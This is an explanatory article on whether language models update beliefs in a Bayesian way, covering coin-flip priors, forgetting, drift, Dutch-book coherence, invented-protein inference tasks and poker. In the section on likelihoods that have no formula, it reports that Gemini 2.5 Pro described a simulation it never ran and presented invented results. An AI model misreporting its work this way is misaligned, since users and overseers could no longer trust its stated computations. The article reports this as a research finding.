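Gupta and colleagues conclude that flips outweigh a stated bias, but they report no test in which the two disagree. In one experiment the models mostly ignored the stated bias, and in another they learned from the flips. Neither experiment shows what the models would do if told that a coin lands heads 80% of the time and then shown a run of tails. The correct answer in that case is also not obvious.

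### Why "80% heads" is not a complete prior

A single percentage such as "10%" is a complete prior for whether an email is spam, because it also gives the probability that the email isn't spam. A coin's bias can be any number from 0 to 1, so a prior has to specify how plausible each value is. Two people may both expect 80% heads, but someone who has flipped the coin ten times should change their mind much more easily than someone who has flipped it a thousand times.

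Statisticians usually describe such a prior with a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) gives each possible bias θ a density proportional to θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1). The numbers a and b work like counts of earlier heads and tails, so the expected bias is a / (a + b), and the sum a + b is the strength of the prior. Observing k heads in n flips multiplies the density by θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k), which turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Updating therefore only requires adding the new counts to the old ones:

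P(next flip is heads) = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

Suppose someone states a bias of 80%, and the coin then lands on heads in 6 of 20 flips. The answer depends on how strongly we hold the 80%:

| Strength of the stated 80% | Prior | After the flips | Next flip is heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 earlier flips | Beta(8, 2) | Beta(14, 16) | 47% |
| 100 earlier flips | Beta(80, 20) | Beta(86, 34) | 72% |
| 1,000 earlier flips | Beta(800, 200) | Beta(806, 214) | 79% |
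| Known fact | Exactly 80% | Exactly 80% | 80% |

The log-odds standard does not work here because it assumes that the evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds under both priors. Seeing 6 heads in 20 flips lowers a stated 80% to 47% and raises a stated 20% to 27% when the prior has a strength of 10. The stated figures differ by 2.77 nats and the updated ones by 0.88, so exact updating gives a ratio of 0.32.

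The same problem can arise with a decision model if the state contains labelled examples as well as a base rate. Suppose the law firm writes that 10% of its mail is spam and adds 20 recent emails, 6 of them spam. The new estimate should be about 16% if the 10% came from 50 emails, but it should stay at about 10% if it came from 5,000. Writing "500 of the last 5,000 emails were spam" would at least give the model the information it needs.

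Words can also express the strength of a prior. *LLM-Prior* (2025) describes a method in which a language model translates a verbal belief into a Beta distribution and a formula updates it. For a coin "believed to be fair" by a speaker who was "quite confident", the model returned Beta(5, 5). For a speaker "very certain" that the coin strongly favors heads, it returned Beta(18, 2). For a speaker with no information, it returned Beta(1, 1), which makes every bias equally likely.

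These choices are in a sensible order, but the first, Beta(5, 5), seems weak. It leaves a 53% chance that the bias lies outside 40% to 60%, which is a lot of doubt for someone who is quite confident that a coin is fair. After 8 heads in 10 flips, the predicted chance of heads would already be 65%.

All four priors in the table predict 80% before the first flip, so a model's answer to a single question cannot show how strong its prior is. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) recover the strength by having a model continue the sequence many times. They trained a transformer on sequences of zeros and ones from simulated coins, with every bias equally likely. After a sequence with 5 ones and 27 zeros, they generated many long continuations and calculated the share of ones in each completed sequence. These shares varied about as much as the correct posterior,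 Beta(6, 28).

A transformer can therefore learn a prior of the right strength from suitable training data. The same method could show how much weight a language model gives to a stated 80% chance of heads. If it treats the figure as a known fact, long continuations should all contain close to 80% heads, but if it gives the figure the weight of ten flips, the share of heads should vary widely from one continuation to another.

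### Was it a mistake to follow the flips?

Gupta and colleagues used the sentence "they land on heads X% of the time", which reads as a fact about the coins. Before any flips, the right prediction is X% whether a model treats the sentence as a fact or as a belief of any strength, so the base models were wrong not to use it. Laubrock's base models similarly underweighted stated shares.

After flips that contradict the sentence, a literal reader should stay at 80%. But people sometimes make false statements, and a sensible reader allows for that. A coin with a bias of 80% has only about a 1 in 600,000 chance of giving exactly 6 heads in 20 flips. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that the statement is true, and considers every bias equally likely if it is false. In the second case, 6 heads have a chance of 1 in 21, because every number of heads from 0 to 20 is equally likely. The odds that the statement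 is true become:

99 × (1 / 600,000) / (1 / 21) ≈ 0.0035

The reader should now think the statement is almost certainly false and give heads a 32% chance on the next flip. Although the reader started with only 1% doubt about the statement, the flips now almost entirely determine the prediction.

If the coin had landed on heads 14 times instead, the same reader would stay at 80%, because 14 heads are not unusual for such a coin. No single Beta prior produces both results. With Beta(8, 2), the estimate would fall to 73% after 14 heads, and with Beta(800, 200), it would still be 79% after only 6. Following the flips is therefore reasonable when they make the stated bias hard to believe, but a mistake when they fit it well.

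A good test would specify whether the stated bias was measured or guessed, and would vary how far the flips depart from it. The newer coin test in *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) comes close. The researchers wrote one prompt that describes the coin as fair and another that describes its bias as unknown, but their main experiments use only the second. Neither they nor Gupta and colleagues report what happens when a long series of flips conflicts with a stated bias.

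### A short memory for flips

To examine the updates themselves, Gupta and colleagues showed models a sequence of 100 flips in which the coin changed halfway. The chance of heads was 75% for the first 50 flips and 25% for the rest. They compared the predictions after each flip with a Beta distribution that gradually forgets:

a ← γ × a + 1 if the flip is heads, otherwise γ × a

b ← γ × b + 1 if the flip is tails, otherwise γ × b

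With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With γ = 0.9, the latest flip counts fully, the one before counts 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. Over a long sequence, the weights add up to 1 / (1 − γ), or 10 in this example. The table gives each model's best-fitting γ and the corresponding total weight.

| Model | γ, base | Total weight in flips | γ, instruction-tuned | Total weight in flips |
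|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the updates as broadly Bayesian with a slight discount on the evidence, and attribute most of the remaining error to poor starting priors. This rule closely fit some models' predictions, but "slight" understates the discount. After 100 flips, the instruction-tuned Llama's predictions reflected only about two flips' worth of evidence.

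Forgetting also weakens the prior. In correct updating, a prior worth 100 flips keeps that strength however many flips follow. With the base Llama's γ, the prior's strength falls to about 8 after 20 flips, roughly the combined discounted weight of those flips. With the instruction-tuned Llama's γ, it falls to almost zero. If a model follows this rule, even a stated bias that it initially accepts will soon have little effect.

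Some forgetting is reasonable when a coin's bias can change. This coin's bias did change, although the prompt gave no warning. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found the same pattern with dice and with numbers drawn from a bell curve, again with a sudden change halfway. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. The fitted γ was below 1 in every case, and lower after instruction tuning.

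The two studies have conflicting findings on the role of attention, which a transformer uses to draw on earlier parts of its input. Gupta and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how much attention the model gave a group of flips and the quality of its estimate. In Zhang and colleagues' die test, Llama followed the fitted rule more closely when it attended more to past rolls, with a correlation of −0.85 between attention and error.

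Samanta and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 100 flips of coins with biases fixed at 25%, 50% and 75%. They compared each prediction with the exact Bayesian prediction from a Beta(1, 1) prior. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. The researchers call the agreement with Bayes' theorem that Gupta and colleagues reported "highly circumstantial".

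Part of the overshoot may come from the wording of the question. Samanta and colleagues told the models to "Predict the next flip" and to reply with only A or B. If a model reads this as a request for the best answer, as Jev may have done with the ticket labels, it will put nearly all its probability on heads when the coin has landed on heads 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues instead gave the models the beginning of a sentence to complete. Completing it plausibly is more consistent with giving heads a 75% chance.

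How the flips were divided into messages also mattered, especially for small models. Given the same flips and running totals, Qwen 2.5 3B was off by an average of 26 percentage points with one flip per message, 15 with ten per message, and 18 with all 100 in one message.

These newer experiments use models from 2024, so they do not show how current frontier models handle coin flips. Their main lesson is that the test method matters, because a model that seems to update correctly with one prompt may not with another.

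### Predictions that drift without new data

Bayes' theorem also limits how a prediction can change when a model has learned nothing new. Take Beta(8, 2), which gives heads 80%. If the next flip is heads, the prediction rises to 9/11, or 81.8%. If it is tails, the prediction falls to 8/11, or 72.7%. Weighting these by their probabilities gives the original figure:

0.8 × 81.8% + 0.2 × 72.7% = 80%

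A Bayesian forecaster's prediction may change, but the forecaster should expect no rise or fall on average. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) turned this into a test in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Their motivating example is a drug trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have finished treatment. A company repeatedly asks a language model to invent results for the other 50 and uses the average to decide whether to continue the trial. The invented results contain no information about the drug. If the model's predictions drift as it adds invented patients, it is treating its own output as evidence, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucinations".

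They gave models 50 flips of a coin and had them generate either 25 or 100 more. They checked whether the average result stayed constant along the generated sequence, and whether earlier generated flips predicted later changes. Most models passed with 25 flips, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 flips. Nearly all the models failed when the data were numbers from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed when the data were short descriptions of patients.

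Falck and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way. The models, which also included Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3, are now several generations old. A later theoretical paper, *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues, 2025), traces the drift to positional encodings, which mark each token's position in the text for a transformer. The order of the flips is irrelevant to a Bayesian who knows that the bias is constant.

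A model that fails this test is not doing Bayesian updating, but other rules can pass it too. For example, starting from a = 8 and b = 2, the forgetful rule with γ = 0.5 predicts 83.3% after heads and 66.7% after tails, and the weighted average is again 80%. A model that always answers 50% also passes, so the test cannot show whether a model gives a stated prior the right weight.

A separate check by Falck and colleagues can detect forgetting. A Bayesian becomes more certain about the bias as it observes more flips, so the sequences it generates should differ less from one another. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, these differences shrank more slowly than they should have, a pattern that forgetting would produce.

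### Drift in ordinary questions

Few people ask language models to continue coin flips. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for drift with multiple-choice questions instead. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same question repeatedly, with all the previous answers still in the text. Since the models received no new facts, the average probability of each option should have stayed the same.

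It changed markedly over about the first five answers and then settled. The drift was smaller when the researchers first asked the question several times separately and put those answers in the prompt. Further training also reduced it.

Stable answers could still be inaccurate or poorly calibrated. On a test of common-sense questions, Llama got 78% right when asked once, but 50% when the researchers used its long-run answer frequencies without first adding separate answers to the prompt. With five separate answers in the prompt, accuracy returned to 78%, but calibration error was 0.197, compared with 0.107 when asked once. On general knowledge questions, the same method reduced calibration error from 0.246 to 0.128.

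He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the idea to models that reason in writing before they answer. A second model read each reasoning step and rated how probable the first model seemed to consider a claim. The researchers then measured whether the starting probability predicted the direction of later changes:

change in probability = M × starting probability + constant + error

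M should be zero for a Bayesian. It was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so probabilities that started high tended to rise relative to those that started low. M averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, so a starting probability 10 points higher went with a change 0.37 points higher at each step. Combinations with M further from zero also tended to produce less accurate forecasts.

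The models in that study, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are no longer current. The ratings are based on how the reasoning is worded, so a model that states a view cautiously at first and more firmly later would get a positive M even if its estimate hadn't changed.

A decision model writes no text, but it can still drift if its user puts earlier answers back into the state. Suppose the law firm's software adds Jev's last five verdicts on an email to the state and asks about the same email again. The verdicts contain no information about the email that Jev didn't already have, so on average they should not change the probability. The firm can check this on a few hundred unlabeled emails by comparing Jev's answers with and without the verdicts.

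## Hypotheses, priors and evidence in one conversation

In a single conversation, a user can give a language model the possible explanations for something, the prior probability of each, and the evidence, then ask how probable each explanation is now. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared models' answers to such requests with the exact posterior. They are interested in AI scientists, systems that choose experiments and interpret the results with little human help.

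Models that answered immediately made large errors, which grew as evidence accumulated. Recent models that could think before answering came close to the exact posterior when the conversation contained everything needed to calculate it by hand.

### Bets that guarantee a loss

Comparing a model's answer with an exact posterior makes sense only if the answer is coherent, so Filbry and colleagues tested coherence first. They used the betting test from the experiment in which Jev's probabilities for three labels added up to 114%. The test treats each probability as the price at which the model buys or sells a $1 ticket. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed profit a Dutch book, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. The test also works for events that have not happened yet.

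Filbry and colleagues built 30 scenarios from questions about future events, ten for each of three rules. The rules are that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 100%, two wordings of the same event must get the same probability, and an event can't be less probable than a narrower event it includes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the last rule when asked about the war in Ukraine. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. If the model traded tickets at these odds, each paying $1 if its outcome occurred, a bettor could buy the first ticket from the model for 60 cents and sell it the second for 80 cents. The first ticket pays whenever the second does, so the bettor would keep at least 20 cents.

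When each question had its own chat, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When related questions were in the same chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model without a thinking mode, also improved.

These failure rates count every discrepancy, however small. Some of the paired wordings are also not quite equivalent, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Measuring the size of the incoherence helps show how serious it is. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) does this for forecasts of stock returns.

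They divided a stock's next daily return into four ranges and asked 15 models about all 14 events formed by combinations of those ranges. Then they calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar of bets. A profit of one cent means the model's probabilities could be made coherent by changing each by at most one percentage point.

In one case, a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to "a small fall or a small rise". The last figure should be 78.33%, the sum of the first two. Spreading the 3.34-point gap evenly over the three probabilities changes each by about 1.11 points, so the guaranteed profit is about 1.11 cents per dollar.

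Average profits ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Random variation explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions. This model generates reasoning before it answers, so such reasoning does not guarantee coherence between separate requests. Asking about all 14 events in one request reduced its profit to about what rounding would cause.

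A model can make an answer consistent with its earlier answers only if those answers are in the text it is given. This limit also applies to Jev between questions in the same request, because it answers each one in isolation.

Coherence within a chat doesn't show which probability is right. Asked separately, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. If it stuck to whichever answer came first, each chat would be coherent, but the prior for a blockade would be 35% in one and 12% in the other.

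Correcting separate answers afterwards is also difficult. Kotawala (2026) gives an example where the probabilities of four outcomes add up to 250%, even though exactly one of them can occur. Retrieving extra information, telling the model about the full set of outcomes, and asking another model to combine the answers all failed or made matters worse.

Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when the prompt stated the base rate, given as the share of the last 60 returns in each range. It became much less coherent when the prompt told it to count the returns itself and then adjust the shares using its judgment, perhaps because it adjusted them differently for each event. Adding the irrelevant remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" also reduced coherence.

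Some kinds of incoherence are more closely related to a model's forecasting accuracy than others. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten rules to older models on two sets of questions. Models that broke the product rule behind Bayes' theorem more badly also made worse forecasts, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets. For the negation rule, which requires the probabilities that an event will and won't happen to sum to one, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The early thinking model o1-mini, asked for the two probabilities in separate requests, broke this rule in 58% and 52% of cases, with a tolerance of about ten percentage points near 50%. Adjusting another model's forecasts to satisfy selected rules made them more coherent but did not reliably make them more accurate.

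### One measurement and four proteins

To calculate an exact posterior, experimenters have to specify every probability. Filbry and colleagues did this with ProteinWorld, a set of invented proteins with randomly chosen properties. Since the proteins don't exist, a model cannot have learned the answer in training.

In the simple version, each protein's attributes follow bell curves with a stated mean and variance. An experiment reveals the exact value of one attribute, and the model has to work out which protein it came from. The prompt includes all the curves, the prior and the results.

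One example has four proteins, each with a prior of 25%, and a single measurement of −1.4657. The likelihood of the measurement for each protein is the height of its curve at that point:

likelihood = 1 / √(2π × variance) × exp(−(measurement − mean)² / (2 × variance))

| Protein | Mean | Variance | Likelihood | Exact posterior | Gemma 4 31B, no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | −0.7836 | 0.4302 | 0.3541 | 96.7% | 64.3% |
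| Nebulase | 0.9432 | 0.8075 | 0.0122 | 3.3% | 35.7% |
| Thalassogen | 1.2265 | 0.2086 | almost 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cryovitin | −0.1218 | 0.0160 | almost 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Because the priors are equal, each posterior is the protein's likelihood divided by the sum of all four likelihoods. Without thinking, Gemma picked the right protein and ruled out the two that the measurement excludes, but it favored Xylocorein over Nebulase too weakly. The measurement is 29 times as likely for Xylocorein, which should move the log-odds by 3.37 nats. Gemma's answer moved them by 0.59 nats, or 17% of the correct amount. With thinking, its answer matched the exact posterior to three decimals.

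### Measuring the distance from the exact posterior

To reduce errors like this to one number, Filbry and colleagues used the KL divergence, which also appeared in the tests of Jev on fair coins and invented worlds. For any number of hypotheses, it is:

KL = sum of p × ln(p / q) over all hypotheses

Here p is the exact posterior of a hypothesis and q is the model's probability for it. Only two proteins matter in the example:

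0.967 × ln(0.967 / 0.643) + 0.033 × ln(0.033 / 0.357) = 0.395 − 0.079 ≈ 0.32

This version of the measure heavily penalizes a model for ruling out a hypothesis that is still possible. If Gemma had assigned 100% to Xylocorein and 0% to Nebulase, its probabilities would have been off by 3 points instead of 32, but the divergence would still have been 0.31. Filbry and colleagues chose this version because no later evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability from zero.

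A probability of zero would make the divergence infinite, so they replaced very small probabilities with one in a million. A model that rules out a hypothesis that is certain still scores 13.8. One such answer among 40 would raise the average by 0.35, more than if every answer were as far off as Gemma's. A high average can therefore come from moderate errors in most runs or from very large errors in a few.

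### What thinking supplies

The main test used eight proteins and six experiments. Filbry and colleagues generated five worlds and made each protein the correct answer once in each world, for 40 runs. They tested five open-weight models, none of them in thinking mode: Qwen 2.5 32B and Phi-4 from 2024, and the newer Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B.

After only a few experiments, all five models gave probabilities far from the exact posterior. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability. The older ones did no better than guessing.

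The errors grew as each new result added another likelihood for the models to combine. If every result favors one protein over another by 1 nat and a model counts only half of that, its log-odds are off by 0.5 nats after one experiment and by 3 nats after six. The growth did not come from models building on their own earlier posteriors, because after every experiment the prompt gave the original prior again, along with all the results so far.

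With thinking, the three newer models stayed close to the exact posterior through all six experiments. In its written reasoning, Gemma copied the prior, the means and the variances from the prompt, calculated the likelihood for one protein at a time, multiplied each likelihood by its prior, and divided by the total. Thinking puts the intermediate results into the text, where later steps can use them.

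Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or cases where the model reached its length limit before the final division. While thinking, the models also often spent thousands of tokens rechecking a correct answer, which is a drawback for anyone who chose a decision model for its speed and price.

We can learn little from the published protein examples about how much weight a model gives the prior, because the priors are equal and a model that ignored them would get the same answer. Updating from an uneven prior takes little extra work. If Xylocorein had started at 10% and Nebulase at 90%, the same steps would give Xylocorein 76%. On the ticket problems of Duan and colleagues, thinking models handled uneven priors almost perfectly.

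In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026), by contrast, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were asked to "think step by step" before making a numerical prediction, and they were right in only 9.0%, 6.0% and 7.5% of cases. Guessing would give 6.25%. Yet the probabilities GPT-4o gave to possible next tokens roughly followed the shape of the Bayesian curve. Asking a model to reason step by step therefore doesn't guarantee a correct update. The result doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the poor predictions, because it rests on one prompt and small samples and compares two ways of getting an answer out of a model.

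### When the likelihood has no formula

In the harder version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another and the experiments reveal them only indirectly. The likelihood of a result is then an average over all the values the hidden attributes might have, and no formula gives that average. The usual solution is to estimate it by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws many random values for the attributes and averages the resulting likelihoods.

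Gemini 2.5 Pro set up this problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation. It could not run one, but its reasoning described the simulation as if it had, and it reported invented results. When the instructions ruled out simulation, it simplified the problem so much that it excluded two proteins that were still quite likely. The table shows an example with four proteins, equal priors and two experiments. The bottom row is calculated from the figures above it.

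| Protein | Reference posterior | Thinking | Thinking, simulation ruled out | Thinking and running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0.0% | 26.6% |
| KL divergence | – | 1.07 | 4.89 | 0.001 |

The two experiments contained little information, so the right answer was close to the prior. Ignoring them and repeating the prior of 25% for every protein would have given a divergence of only 0.04, far better than the answer Gemini reached by thinking in this example.

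Once Gemini could run Python code, it wrote a program that drew a million samples for each protein, and its answer almost matched the reference. The reference also comes from a simulation, so chance could explain the small difference. Not all thinking models invent results. Gemma 4 31B recognized that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation.

### Choosing what to find out next

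A scientist also uses the posterior to decide on the next experiment, so Filbry and colleagues used each model's beliefs to choose the next experiment with the highest expected information gain, which should reduce uncertainty most on average. If eight proteins are equally likely, for example, a test that separates four from the other four is better than one that separates one from the other seven. A model with the wrong posterior may pick a test that separates proteins it should already have ruled out.

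For comparison, a program updated its probabilities exactly and chose its own experiments. Without thinking, every model eventually gave the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than the program did. With thinking, Gemma 4 31B matched the program in the simple protein worlds. Gemini matched the program in the harder worlds when able to run code.

Filbry and colleagues also used the game Twenty Questions, in which the hidden answer was one of 40 animals, such as a yak, a flying fox or a platypus. The models did not have this list, so they proposed both the animals and the yes-or-no questions themselves. After each answer, they estimated how well each animal they had proposed fitted all the answers so far. The researchers rescaled these estimates to sum to 100%.

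Nobody had specified the chance that the answer to "Does it swim?" is yes for a platypus, so the reference posterior used the model's own probability for each single answer. It therefore measured whether the model's probabilities were consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives the three answers so far probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70% for one animal, and 90% each for another. The products are 0.50 and 0.73, so the first animal should be about 69% as probable as the second.

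Without thinking, the models did not stay consistent for long, and the weaker ones ended with almost no correct guesses. Thinking made all three newer models more consistent, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But checking for self-consistency does not detect factual mistakes. If the answer was a flying fox, a model that believed flying foxes were birds could update perfectly and still rule out the answer as soon as it learned that the animal was a mammal.

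In BED-LLM, an earlier system for Twenty Questions, the model proposes animals and questions and estimates how likely a given answer is for a given animal. Code then combines these estimates into beliefs and picks the next question. Filbry and colleagues compared BED-LLM with a simple prompt that asks a thinking model to do the whole procedure itself. The simple prompt worked about as well, and they suggest that strict frameworks like BED-LLM may no longer be necessary.

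That conclusion is better supported for playing the game than for calculating probabilities. The comparison counted correct guesses, and most answers in Twenty Questions either fit an animal or rule it out, so a model can win by crossing animals off a list. In a medical diagnosis, a symptom might be only twice as likely with one disease as with another. The size of each update then matters more, which strengthens the case for doing the multiplication in code.

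A model may also form a good posterior but fail to apply it. Samanta and colleagues told models the average film ratings of four types of viewer, revealed one viewer's ratings message by message, and asked the models to identify the viewer's type and predict the viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. The models were from 2024 and answered without reasoning first, so current models may do better.

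### A poker opponent's hidden cards

Poker requires the same kind of update, and a language model did it very badly. Ilanyan and Jain tested this in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop. They had Llama 3.1 70B play poker against one opponent and collected 1,084 of its stated beliefs about the opponent's hand.

The cards provide the prior, because a player who knows some of them can count the hands that the opponent might still hold. The opponent's bets are the evidence, but their likelihood depends on how the opponent plays. Suppose 66% of the possible hands are weak. If a cautious opponent raises with 20% of weak hands and 60% of the others, the chance of a weak hand falls to 39% after a raise. If the opponent bluffs often, raising with 50% of weak hands and 60% of the others, it falls only to 62%.

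Ilanyan and Jain compared Llama's beliefs with two references, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. Llama gave weak hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. This is an error of 2.25 nats in log-odds, slightly more than the difference between the retailer's and the law firm's spam rates.

Llama's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06, so the correct update accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in Llama's updates. This is worse than consistent overreaction, which a user could correct by dividing every change in log-odds by the same number. Dividing Llama's updates would give them a more reasonable size, but strong evidence would still have about the same effect as weak evidence.

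Ilanyan and Jain call this "belief inertia" because Llama's beliefs were closer to the reference that ignored the opponent's actions. The difference in distance was only 0.014 on a scale with a maximum of about 1. "Inertia" is also an odd name for updates that are too large, and another phrase from their summary, "near-fixed-magnitude updates", describes the problem better.

Llama 3.1 70B can also update too little. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) examined the beliefs about an opponent encoded inside the model over many rounds of simple games. Early updates were about the right size, but later ones were too small. The study also found that these internal beliefs were substantially more accurate than what models reported in words. The poker study, which found overreaction, used stated beliefs, so the difference may come from the method of measurement as well as from the game.

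### Why the protein and poker results differ

The most obvious difference is that Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024 and has no thinking mode, whereas the good protein results came from newer models that have one. In the protein worlds, the two 2024 models did no better than guessing, even though the prompt contained every likelihood they needed. An old model that answers immediately might therefore fail at poker even if it were given an exact description of how its opponent played.

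ProteinWorld also differs from poker in that it states the curve for every attribute of every protein, leaving only the calculation. A poker player normally has to infer the opponent's strategy from earlier hands. If the strategy is unknown, a thinking model can count the cards, assume some likelihoods and multiply correctly, but its answer will be no more accurate than its assumptions. In the example above, mistaking a bluffer for a cautious player changes the answer from 62% to 39%, even though the arithmetic is correct.

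To separate these explanations, someone could give a current thinking model the same poker hands with and without a description of the opponent's strategy. If it did well only with the description, the missing likelihoods would be the main problem. If it did well both times, the 2024 result would mostly be due to the age of the model.

Other tests suggest that models would still struggle if they were not given the likelihoods. In Dai and colleagues' invented worlds, models had to estimate likelihoods from descriptions or examples, and thinking gave GPT-5.6 Luna no consistent advantage over Jev. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B trusted sources of information. With thinking on or off, the models trusted sources with specious numbers about as much as sources with plausible ones.

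A model that does not detect bad numbers will get the likelihood ratio of a report wrong, and its posterior will then be wrong even if it uses thinking. Users who know the error rates of a test or a source should therefore state them along with the prior. Users who don't know them can ask a thinking model to list the likelihoods it assumed, so that someone who knows the subject can check them before anyone relies on the result.

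## A model's own beliefs and a user's opinion

The ticket problems and protein worlds included every probability a model needed, so each had one exact answer. Most background knowledge doesn't come with probabilities. An engineer may know that the factory has just changed suppliers, but not how much that should raise the probability of a defect.

Researchers can still test the update by asking the model for the missing numbers. They ask for its prior, its likelihoods and its posterior in separate conversations, then check whether the posterior follows from the rest. They call these probabilities the model's "beliefs", usually without assuming that it believes things as people do. Suppose a model gives these answers about a part:

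| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How probable is it that the part is defective? | 20% |
| If the part is defective, how probable is a recent change of supplier? | 60% |
| If the part is sound, how probable is a recent change of supplier? | 15% |
| The supplier has recently changed. How probable is it that the part is defective? | 35% |

The likelihood ratio is 4, which should raise a prior of 20% to 50%. The model answered 35%, so its log-odds rose by 0.77 nats, 55% of the correct 1.39.

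Like other tests of coherence, this one doesn't show which answer is wrong. The 35% would be correct if the likelihood ratio were 2.15, so the model may have exaggerated the likelihoods instead of underweighting the evidence.

### Correlation and slope

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, applied this method to language models without post-training. One of their ten topics was novelists. For the prior, they measured the probability that a model continues "My favourite author is" with "Jane Austen" or with "William Shakespeare". For the posterior, they measured the same probability after inserting evidence such as "I prefer reading social observers." For the likelihood, they put the sentence naming the author before the evidence and measured the probability of the words "social observers".

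The list of possible authors has no end, so they compared two at a time:

expected update = ln [P(evidence | Austen) / P(evidence | Shakespeare)]

observed update = ln [P(Austen | evidence) / P(Shakespeare | evidence)] − ln [P(Austen) / P(Shakespeare)]

Bayes' theorem requires the two updates to be equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between them across all 6,460 combinations of subject, pair, evidence and preceding conversation. The table gives a smaller and a larger model from each of the five families. The slope is for the straight line that best predicts the observed update from the expected one. The last column gives how often the two updates had the same direction.

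| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 and 1.6 | 0.48 and 0.60 | 0.35 and 0.33 | 64% and 68% |
| Pythia | 0.2 and 12.0 | 0.51 and 0.68 | 0.34 and 0.40 | 64% and 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 and 10.3 | 0.59 and 0.69 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 70% and 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 and 8.0 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 0.38 and 0.46 | 74% and 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 and 14.8 | 0.67 and 0.74 | 0.39 and 0.48 | 74% and 76% |

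The BCC rose with model size in every family, except for the two largest GPT-2 models. Across all models, its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.91. Models with a higher BCC also did better on four of six common benchmarks.

A model can have a high BCC and still update by the wrong amount. Suppose three pieces of evidence should move the log-odds by 3, 1 and −2 nats, and a model always moves a third as far, by 1, 0.33 and −0.67. The correlation is 1, but when the camera flags a part from the line with 2% defects, this model would answer 5% instead of 29%. The slope, which is one third, shows the error. In GPT-2, the larger model had the higher BCC but the lower slope.

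A user therefore needs both the correlation and the slope, but even together they don't detect a constant bias. If reading any evidence at all added an extra 1 nat to a model's suspicion of a part, neither number would change.

Imran and colleagues considered measuring the average squared difference between the two updates, which would detect both problems. They rejected this measure because a model that gives every word the same probability would get a perfect score, much as the program that ignores its input gets the top score on JevBench. They also suspect that it gives worse scores to models that make confident predictions, which could explain why an earlier study found GPT-4 no more Bayesian than GPT-3.5.

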